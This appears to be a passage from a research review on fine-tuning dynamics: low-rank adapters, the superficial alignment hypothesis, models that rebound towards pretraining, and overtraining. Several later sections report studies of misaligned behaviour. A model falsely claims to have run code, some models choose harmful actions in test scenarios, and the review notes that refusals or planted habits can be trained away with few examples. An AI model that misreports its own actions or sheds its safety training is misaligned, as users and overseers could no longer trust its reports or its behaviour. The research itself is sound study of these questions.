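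Perhaps Qwen had already seen similar problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's pretraining on web text leaves it susceptible to contamination, meaning that its training text may have included test material. The paper names MATH-500, AMC and AIME, which supply three of the six tests in the second experiment, but not GSM8K. It also notes that striking gains from RL on Qwen seldom carry over to Llama. Qwen's developers say they removed passages that overlapped heavily with test questions, but a filter that looks for matching sequences can miss a reworded problem. If exposure does explain the gap, a tiny update works on Qwen because there is little left to learn, and the result fits the view that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught.

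Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used TinyLoRA for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with RL. Then they trained a TinyLoRA "student" on the student's own answers, using the first model's word-by-word predictions as feedback. The students kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy, with updates that were on average 14,796 times more compressible. So tiny updates can work outside math too. But a computer can check the answers in all four subjects, which it can't do for the waste office's conversations about repairs.

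Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks with just a handful of parameters. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in their table has 7.6 billion parameters, and a trillion is about 130 times that. It also depends on the trend continuing outside mathematics and outside Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, and note that nobody has shown that their degree of compression is possible in much larger models without losing performance.

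### Why reinforcement learning needs a smaller update than imitation

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by what the model must absorb under each method. A written solution contains both the reasoning that matters and a particular choice of words. SFT does not separate them, so the model uses capacity on both. In RL, the model's answers vary at random, and only the score carries information about the task. Features that help correlate with high scores, and the rest average out.

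Thinking Machines estimates that an answer graded right or wrong provides at most about one bit of information, while imitation provides about one bit per token (a word or part of a word). Its RL run on about 10,000 problems, with 32 answers each, could therefore provide at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times that many parameters. For the waste office, 500 example conversations of 300 tokens each would provide about 150,000 bits, while grading eight answers to each of 500 residents' questions as good or bad would provide at most 4,000.

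These are upper limits, and the TinyLoRA result is far below them. Its GSM8K run scored 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 answers, which could have provided one bit each, but the 13 parameters hold only 208 bits in total. The pretrained model must therefore already have contained almost everything needed to solve the problems.

The number of bits per answer can't be the whole explanation. Feedback on every token carries much more information than a single score, yet in Zhu and colleagues' math experiments, TinyLoRA students trained with it earned 10% higher rewards than those trained with direct RL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also used per-token feedback, training a rank-32 adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% of the parameters to match an RL-trained model's predictions on 100 problems. The adapter equaled that model's accuracy in all four pairs of models.

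The source of the training text may matter as much. In RL and in Zhu and colleagues' second stage, the model trains on its own answers, while in SFT on GSM8K it trained on answers written by someone else. Morris and colleagues caution that results might differ if SFT used the model's own outputs. Such a difference would fit Prasad and colleagues' finding that worked answers take fewer parameters to learn when the pretrained model already assigns them high probability.

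### When low rank is enough

Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately each time. In RL on math problems, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. They ran the main comparison on Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its math, so the main objection to TinyLoRA doesn't apply to this result. However, the rank 1 update had three million parameters, while TinyLoRA's had only 13.

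In supervised fine-tuning, how small the update could be depended on the amount of data. Low-rank adapters improved as fast as full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, generally sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter reaching its capacity. They argue that low rank is enough when the adapter covers all the layers and has more parameters than there is information to learn. Placement also mattered at similar parameter counts. Adapters with about 250 million parameters in the attention matrices, which move information between words, did worse than adapters with about 240 million in the matrices that process each word separately.

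*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested adapters of different ranks on 5,000 examples from two business tasks. In both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model, rank 8 was slightly too small, and improvement nearly stopped at rank 64. A rank-64 adapter has roughly 180 million parameters for the smaller model (4.40% of the model's size) and 250 million for the larger (3.07%), so the larger model needed a smaller share but no fewer parameters. Each rank tested was double the one before, so the test could have missed a modest difference in the rank the two models needed.

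The same study found that LoRA's disadvantage against full fine-tuning shrank as models got larger. At rank 64, the gap in prediction error fell from 0.008 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.003 nats in a 32-billion-parameter model. But a rank-64 update has more parameters in a larger model, so this doesn't show that a smaller update would have been enough for the larger model.

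Some material needs a high rank. *LLiMba* (2026) taught Sardinian to a 3-billion-parameter model, and raising the rank to 256 added four to five points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to reference translations. A minority language differs greatly from most of such a model's training data, so it makes sense that 13 numbers, or even rank 8, would not be enough.

### Higher rank can make reinforcement learning worse

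If rank measured only capacity, a higher rank would never hurt much. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found otherwise when they trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 5,399 hard math problems:

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning, which scored 77.3% in the same setup. The collapse above rank 64 is a training failure, since the larger adapters could have represented everything the smaller ones did. With larger batches, rank 64 collapsed too. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the whole training setup, including the batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and say that tuning each rank separately might move the boundary. A failed run therefore doesn't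 show that the update was too small, and a small update may succeed partly because it is easier to train.

Much smaller models showed a different pattern. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of at most 1.5 billion parameters with RL for 24 hours on a single graphics card. Rank 8 consistently fell short. Rank 256 worked best for the general-purpose models and for DeepScaleR, which had already had extensive RL. With it, DeepScaleR's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. But rank 256 harmed the specialized model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

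The two studies are hard to compare, so they support the first view less than they seem to. The 8-billion-parameter model did well at rank 1 and the small ones needed rank 256, but Khan and colleagues had time for fewer than 300 updates in some runs, compared with 674 in Kazakov and Javat's main runs, and the models, problems and learning rates differed too. Models of equal size also behaved very differently within each study. With the best LoRA setting, Qwen3-8B reached 79.3% on the hard problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.7%. Kazakov and Javat suggest this may be because Qwen was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15.6 trillion, but they note that the models also differ in architecture and type of data.

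### The training data stayed the same

These experiments don't show that a larger model can learn from fewer examples, because they all vary the number of trainable parameters and hold the training data fixed. The model with 13 trainable parameters trained on all 7,500 problems three times. The SFT rank sweep used 5,000 examples at every rank, and Zhu and colleagues trained their tiny updates on datasets of 438,908 to 2.5 million problems.

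There is a mathematical connection between the two quantities, however. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fine-tuned model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least its accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty. Leaving out some smaller terms, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems this gives about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with three million 16-bit parameters, it is far more than 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. If a larger model could do the same job with half the bits, half as many problems would give the same guarantee.

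But the formula covers only how well an update carries over to new problems after training has found it, not how many examples training needs to find it. RL has sometimes improved a model's reasoning with a single training problem, and the formula would guarantee nothing in that case, even for a 13-parameter update.

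## The view that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught

If training on one math problem makes a model better at hundreds of others, most of the skill must have been in the model already, because one problem contains very little mathematics. The second view applies this reasoning to fine-tuning in general. If it is right, size helps only because larger models usually learn more from their pretraining text.

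### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of this view in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, they argue, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

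"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without RL. Most of the examples came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chat models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and in 65% of cases for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback. LIMA also did better than LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

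A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence on whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones. LIMA was trained on no conversations longer than one exchange, and 45.2% of its replies in live chats were excellent. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues and trained again from the base model, the share of excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

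The paper's only hint about the effect of model size is in a footnote. A 7-billion-parameter model could also learn from 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. This is weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples, because the paper gives no figures for it and the smaller model was trained with a different batch size.

### One problem and two million answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

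Training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, raised the score to 72.8%. The model could nearly solve this problem before that training. The only hard step was calculating the cube root of 2,048, and in 57.8% of 128 attempts the model answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the answer key's 12.8.

Although the run used only one example, it involved a lot of training. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. Over about 2,000 steps, it wrote about two million answers to the same problem, and its weights were updated about 16,000 times. Before step 100, the model was already getting the training problem right almost every time, but its test scores kept improving long afterwards. Late in the run, its working on the training problem was multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct solution, while its answers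 to other problems were still readable.

Much of the improvement came from giving answers the scoring program could read, rather than from better mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the model often failed to put its final answer in the required box, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this alone raised the MATH500 score to 65.4%, achieving 80% of the full gain. Rewarding correct answers added the other 7.4 points.

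They repeated the experiment on other models. The table gives average scores on six math tests, always with the sail problem as the single example.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
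| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

The first and third models are the same size, but the first had extra pretraining in mathematics and got much more of the available gain from one problem. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse by this measure than its smaller counterpart. In these results, then, prior knowledge predicts the value of a single example better than size does. But the researchers chose the problem using the smallest math model's training record, which may have favored that model. Llama also gained so little from either dataset that its percentage means little.

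*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one well-chosen math problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which tokens RL changes. They had a base model with four billion parameters write solutions to 120 competition problems. Wherever its first choice for the next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they used the RL version's choice. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way. The base model solved 10.0% of the problems on its own and 18.4% with these replacements, while the RL version solved 19.3%. Changing only the base model's opening word to "Alright", the RL version's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%.

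The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could evidently carry out most of the better solutions. But it would not have found them by itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, it solved only 14.7% of the problems. RL had added a small number of choices that the base model lacked.

### Measuring what is already there

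An obvious weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody had defined what it means for a model to "have" a capability. A base model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so in a trivial sense every correct answer is already in it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed task complexity to measure, in bits, how much information one has to add to the model to get good answers.

They start with a task $T$, which consists of a range of inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

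$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

For the waste office, $T$ might be answering residents' questions about broken phones, and $\delta$ might be 80% good answers. A program that did this from nothing would have to contain the English language and a great deal about phones. The conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the shortest length when the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$. That program might be a page of instructions. The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

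$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program can make a pretrained model score highly.

This makes three kinds of evidence comparable. A program can contain a prompt, with instructions or worked examples, and leave the model's weights unchanged. It can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Or it can contain a finished adapter, such as a LoRA update, and attach it to the model. The program's length is the size of its Python script plus the prompt, examples or adapter weights, not counting standard software libraries.

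Prompts and examples are first compressed using the model's predictions. A word to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The same hundred examples therefore take fewer bits with a model that predicts them better.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on grade-school math, English-to-French translation and following instructions. Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), Olmo3 32B solved 72.2%, and with 151 kilobytes it solved 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Most of the shortest programs used prompts, and the script for handling a prompt takes 3,704 bits. So most of the 545-byte program is probably ordinary code,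 and the model may have needed no weight changes.

Top scores required much larger programs. For the two smaller models, the researchers compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. With random weights, Olmo3 7B never got above 1.1% in math. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but that took a program of about 0.6 megabytes. SmolLM3 reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of a full new set of weights. For the post-trained versions of both models, making the program larger than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and in some cases less than a kilobyte was enough.

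Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and later training lets tiny programs reach them. That fits the hypothesis, with two reservations. First, the later training included practice material for both the math and the instruction tests, as they point out. Much of the information missing from the tiny programs was in the 150 gigabytes or more of post-training data. Second, the finished SmolLM3 scored 82.8% in math, while no program they tried raised the pretrained version above 58.4%. Either a better program exists that they didn't find, or the later stages taught the model something. Those stages also included "mid-training" on another 3.2 trillion tokens, which is more like pretraining than fine-tuning.

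### Whether the three models show an effect of size

SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B differ by a factor of about 10,000 in how much it takes to reach their best math scores. But they come from different developers and had different pretraining data, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. Only the two Olmo3 models belong to the same family, and the comparison of checkpoints leaves out the larger one.

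A rough comparison within that family is still possible. Olmo3 7B needed about five million bits to solve 67.6% of the math problems, while Olmo3 32B did better than that with 4,358 bits, less than a thousandth as many. But this target exaggerates the larger model's advantage, because 67.6% is the highest score anyone got from the smaller model, and the last few points before a model's ceiling tend to take many bits. To reach 78.4%, close to its own best score, the larger model needed 1.2 million bits, only about four times fewer than the smaller model needed for its best.

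A bigger problem is that the measure cannot distinguish between the first two views. $C(T_\delta)$ does not depend on the model, so if a larger model needs a shorter program, then by definition it holds more information about the task. One would expect the Olmo3 result whether large networks are easier to change or have just learned more math.

### Scores that keep rising

If fine-tuning only teaches a format, its benefits should run out after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that for many skills they don't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on datasets of up to 10,000 examples, and scores rose along a curve of the form

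$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on grade-school math, $a$ is 18.18 and $b$ is 7.28. That gives about 34% after 100 examples and 62% after 7,500, and each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 1.1. When they sorted the model's mistakes by type, they found that errors of format stopped falling after about 100 examples. Errors of reasoning continued to fall.

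They also found a problem with how Zhou and colleagues had judged success. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the question from the LIMA study, it rated the LIMA-trained copy's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the math-trained copy's in 0.24%. Preference ratings can evidently reward an answer that only looks right, so LIMA's results provide little evidence about skills that have correct answers.

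On the fitted curves, Llama-3 70B reaches about 53% in math after 100 examples. By my reading, the 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 2,500 to match it.

That is a 25-fold difference in examples, but the estimate relies on few training runs for the larger model and on a formula that gives every untrained model a score of zero. Most of the larger model's lead is also already present at 100 examples. After that, each doubling of the data multiplies its score by 1.08, slightly less than for the smaller model. One would expect this if the larger model started out knowing more math.

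Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially but calls the hypothesis that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught wrong. Base models can learn through RL to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of tests, which Lambert considers far from superficial. Lambert also cites RL's growing share of the computation used to train leading models, up from only about 5% for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. Lambert expects the hypothesis to hold only for lighter training, such as specializing a model.

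The growing amount of computation used for fine-tuning is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because bringing out what a model already has can also take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, wrote two million answers to one problem. The wider improvement from RL is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model learned new skills or began to use old ones more reliably.

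Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the critics read too much into the hypothesis, which they treat as a claim about the trade-off between program length and score. A short program may achieve most of the best possible score, while the last few points may take any amount of information. On this reading, the hypothesis need not mean that a few examples bring a model to its best possible score, so rising scores don't contradict it.

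*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer. Such changes were enough for safety behavior but fell short in math. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to this paper with a similar answer. They found that its method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to one layer.

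The reply makes the hypothesis more precise but much harder to refute. Its definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and the researchers decline to set a number for either, so any curve could count as support if someone chose the right point on it. The original corollary, that a small set of examples is enough, still holds for style and for moderate scores.

### What scale can make cheaper

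On this view, a larger model learns a new behavior from fewer examples only if it already contains more of what the behavior requires. Suppose a city's waste office assigns each of 10,000 streets one of five collection days at random. Any program that gets them all right must contain about 23,000 bits of information about the assignments, 2.3 for each street, because no pretraining text could help a model predict them. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has no advantage over one with a billion. But a larger model may need fewer examples to learn to give advice on cracked screens, since repair guides are common online and it has probably retained more of them.

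Testing this view means keeping the model fixed and varying the behavior, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. An earlier search had found prompts that make this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behavior while updating only 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters. False claims of having run code reached 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

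Their results for Gemma3-27b suggest that the amount of training needed depends on a model's existing tendencies as well as its knowledge. The model tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of the adapter was enough to bring that out fully. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%, although it could presumably write Greek already. The office's model could therefore have learned everything about phone repair and still need a good deal of training before it tried to keep phones in use.

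The first two views predict much the same thing for most behaviors that people want, because larger models have usually learned more about those behaviors in pretraining. Their predictions differ when the pretraining text lacks the relevant material, for instance because a developer has filtered it out. In that case, the larger model should still need fewer fine-tuning examples if size itself makes a model easier to change, but this advantage should largely disappear if fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught.

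## The view that larger and longer-trained models resist or undo new training

The third view is that models tend to lose what fine-tuning taught them, and that this tendency grows with scale. The first two views concern how a model acquires a behavior, not whether it keeps it.

Two papers provide most of the support for this view. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models quickly return to their earlier behavior, and that larger models do so faster. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports that fine-tuning does more damage to a model after very long pretraining. The first paper covers both model size and pretraining length, while the second is mainly about length.

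### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining distribution when trained further. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to move away from that distribution, and rebound, which makes it return faster the further fine-tuning has moved it.

Their explanation treats training on a dataset as learning to compress it, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They represent a dataset as a tree in which each fork is a choice of next token and each branch has a probability. A network has limited room, so they assume it stores only the top levels of the tree, and that a larger network stores more levels. A network trained on several datasets stores a single tree, whose probabilities are averages weighted by dataset size.

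Suppose a model has trained on a huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller fine-tuning dataset, and then a third, even smaller dataset arrives. The theorem compares how fast the model's compression of the first two changes as the third one grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and fine-tuning data, $k$ is how many times larger the pretraining data is than the fine-tuning data, and $l$ is the size of the third dataset divided by that of the fine-tuning data. $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the fine-tuning data should change roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues conclude that further training reduces the smaller dataset's influence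 first. They compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak one much further.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are very common and many are rare. Ji and colleagues name this choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. Both assumptions fit the waste office badly, because its several hundred conversations all recommend repair, which makes them much more uniform than the web, and they overlap with repair guides already on the web.

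A bigger problem is that the theorem does not account for the order of training. Suppose the pretraining text contains a million answers about broken phones, of which 10% recommend repair, and the office adds 1,000 that all recommend it. The weighted average is then 10.1%. But fine-tuning comes last, and in practice 1,000 examples can change most of a model's answers, as LIMA showed for style.

The direction of the result is also unclear. The paper defines $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as a constant minus the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length. A higher value should therefore mean better compression, yet the paper describes a rise in both as a loss. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so any evidence that model size matters has to come from the experiments.

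### Training backwards and forwards

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower loss (the prediction error on the training text) in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

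A lower loss doesn't show that the model needed fewer examples, because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. The earlier checkpoints may have written answers that are easier for any model to predict. None of these runs returned to the pretrained model either, since even the earliest checkpoint had trained on a third of the fine-tuning data.

The losses show no clear effect of size either. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models both belong to the Llama 2 family, and the larger one has the wider gap in only four of nine comparisons.

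### Positive reviews, then negative ones

The rebound experiments come closer to counting the examples needed to change a model. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first few words of a review and measured how often it continued in a positive tone. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher rate, but it fell faster during the negative training and ended lower. The rate dropped steeply at first and then leveled off. An experiment with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern.

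They then repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the slower it fell afterwards. They saw the same trend in TinyLlama, a small model, as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, but that test included no smaller models for comparison.

This is the view's best evidence for an effect of size, but it covers only a 14-fold range of model sizes. The paper also reports score curves, not the number of negative reviews needed to bring each model down to the same score.

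A simpler explanation is that larger models learn anything new from fewer examples. Negative reviews directly teach the opposite of the earlier training, so larger models' scores would fall steeply and then level off once they had learned the negative tone. Ji and colleagues also swapped the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the larger models again changed faster. The Qwen results may therefore support the first view, that larger models need fewer examples to learn new behavior. To isolate a pull towards pretraining, researchers would have to make the later training unrelated to the earlier training.

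Under either explanation, a faster return would mean that fewer examples are needed to remove a model's refusals, or a harmful habit that someone had planted in it. It would also be harder for the waste office to make a new objective last.

### Where a retrained model ends up

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, using four datasets that ranged from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten writing styles. They then trained the models on general instructions unrelated to safety. The safe behavior faded, and it faded faster when the original answers had been more uniform.

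They explain this with a formula for how each training step changes the model's answers. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and the model gives an answer of the trained kind with probability $s$. One step then changes $s$ in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\left[F - sC_{+} + (1-s)C_{-}\right]$$

where $F$ is the pull of the new training data. To get $C_+$, one takes the probability of each answer among those of the trained kind, squares it, and adds up the squares. $C_-$ is the same sum for all other answers. If the model knows only one answer of the trained kind, $C_+$ is 1. If it has ten equally likely ones, $C_+$ is 0.1, and the push away from them is a tenth as strong.

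This formula isn't specific to pretraining. The push is against whatever the model currently prefers, so it should work in both directions. Huang and colleagues found that it does. Models they had trained to give harmful advice lost most of that behavior within a few steps of training on correct advice. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they found the return was fast however long the first training had lasted.

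The return was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues stopped the second round of training when the model's outputs scored the same as before the first. For one Gemma model, the average log-probability per token of the positive reviews was −3.000 before any training. After 1,024 steps on positive reviews and a full reversal of the model's tone, it was −2.874, so the model still assigned those reviews a higher probability than it had originally. Models with a longer first round also relearned the behavior faster, even though it had disappeared from their outputs.

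Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide more direct evidence of a return towards pretraining. They fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, picked in different ways from a set of 15,000, and used KL divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from those of the original chat model and its pretrained version. The examples with the largest gradients, which push hardest on the weights, left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to the pretrained version than examples with moderate gradients did (0.14 against 0.18), and further from the chat model (0.25 against 0.17). However, the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, to which the chat model would have given long ones, so part of the shift may only be in format.

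Pretraining can also leave tendencies that extensive fine-tuning does not remove. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a good and a harmful action in test scenarios. An ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose pretraining text included about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. Both models then received the same fine-tuning on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After fine-tuning, with a prompt that encouraged good behavior, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

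But a third model, whose extra documents described AI systems behaving badly, chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model after this fine-tuning. If models were simply pulled back towards their pretraining, it would have chosen that action more often. All the models were the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether such tendencies persist more in larger ones.

### Pretraining for too long

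The main example in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* is OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of reasoning questions. Overall, it was no better than a version with half as much pretraining. The paper uses the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pretraining beyond some point makes the fine-tuned model worse.

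These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so they differed in more than the number of tokens. To remove that confound, the researchers pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, every model's predictions got worse, but more so in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first the gains from more pretraining outweigh this growing sensitivity, but later they don't, so the error after fine-tuning falls and then rises as pretraining gets longer.

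Choosing the best learning rate for each task helped only partly. On four of six tasks, a 30-million-parameter model's error on ordinary web text still eventually rose with more pretraining. Its error on the new task rose in only two, both classification tasks. So a longer-trained model usually learned the new task at least as well, but lost more of its earlier abilities. This doesn't contradict the steady fall in $d_{90}$ during RoBERTa's pretraining, because $d_{90}$ measures only performance on the new task.

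The paper also proves that overtraining occurs in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ reduces the error by $\sigma_n^2$. It also gives noise in the weights one more thing to disrupt, which adds about $2d\nu^2\sigma_n$ to the error, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\nu$ the size of the noise. The net change in error is

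$$(2d\nu^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d = 100$ and $\nu = 0.05$, $2d\nu^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Because each new feature is weaker than the last, further pretraining eventually does harm. A related theorem covers fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. A penalty on large weight changes can delay the harm, but it makes the model worse at the new task.

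### Why longer-trained models are more fragile

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) similarly reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, both in OLMo and in a group of older BERT models. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returns to the OLMo-1B experiment and reduces the damage in two ways, by gradually shifting from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning objective and by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

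Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to the lowering of the learning rate late in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens alone. A lower rate lets a network settle where the error surface is sharper, so a small change in the weights raises the error more. In SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, which was most of pretraining, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. At the same point, fine-tuning began to cause much more forgetting in SmolLM3. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of one to three billion parameters. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports their explanation, reporting that a falling rate improves pretraining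 scores but makes the model less adaptable.

The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. In the small-model experiments on overtraining, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

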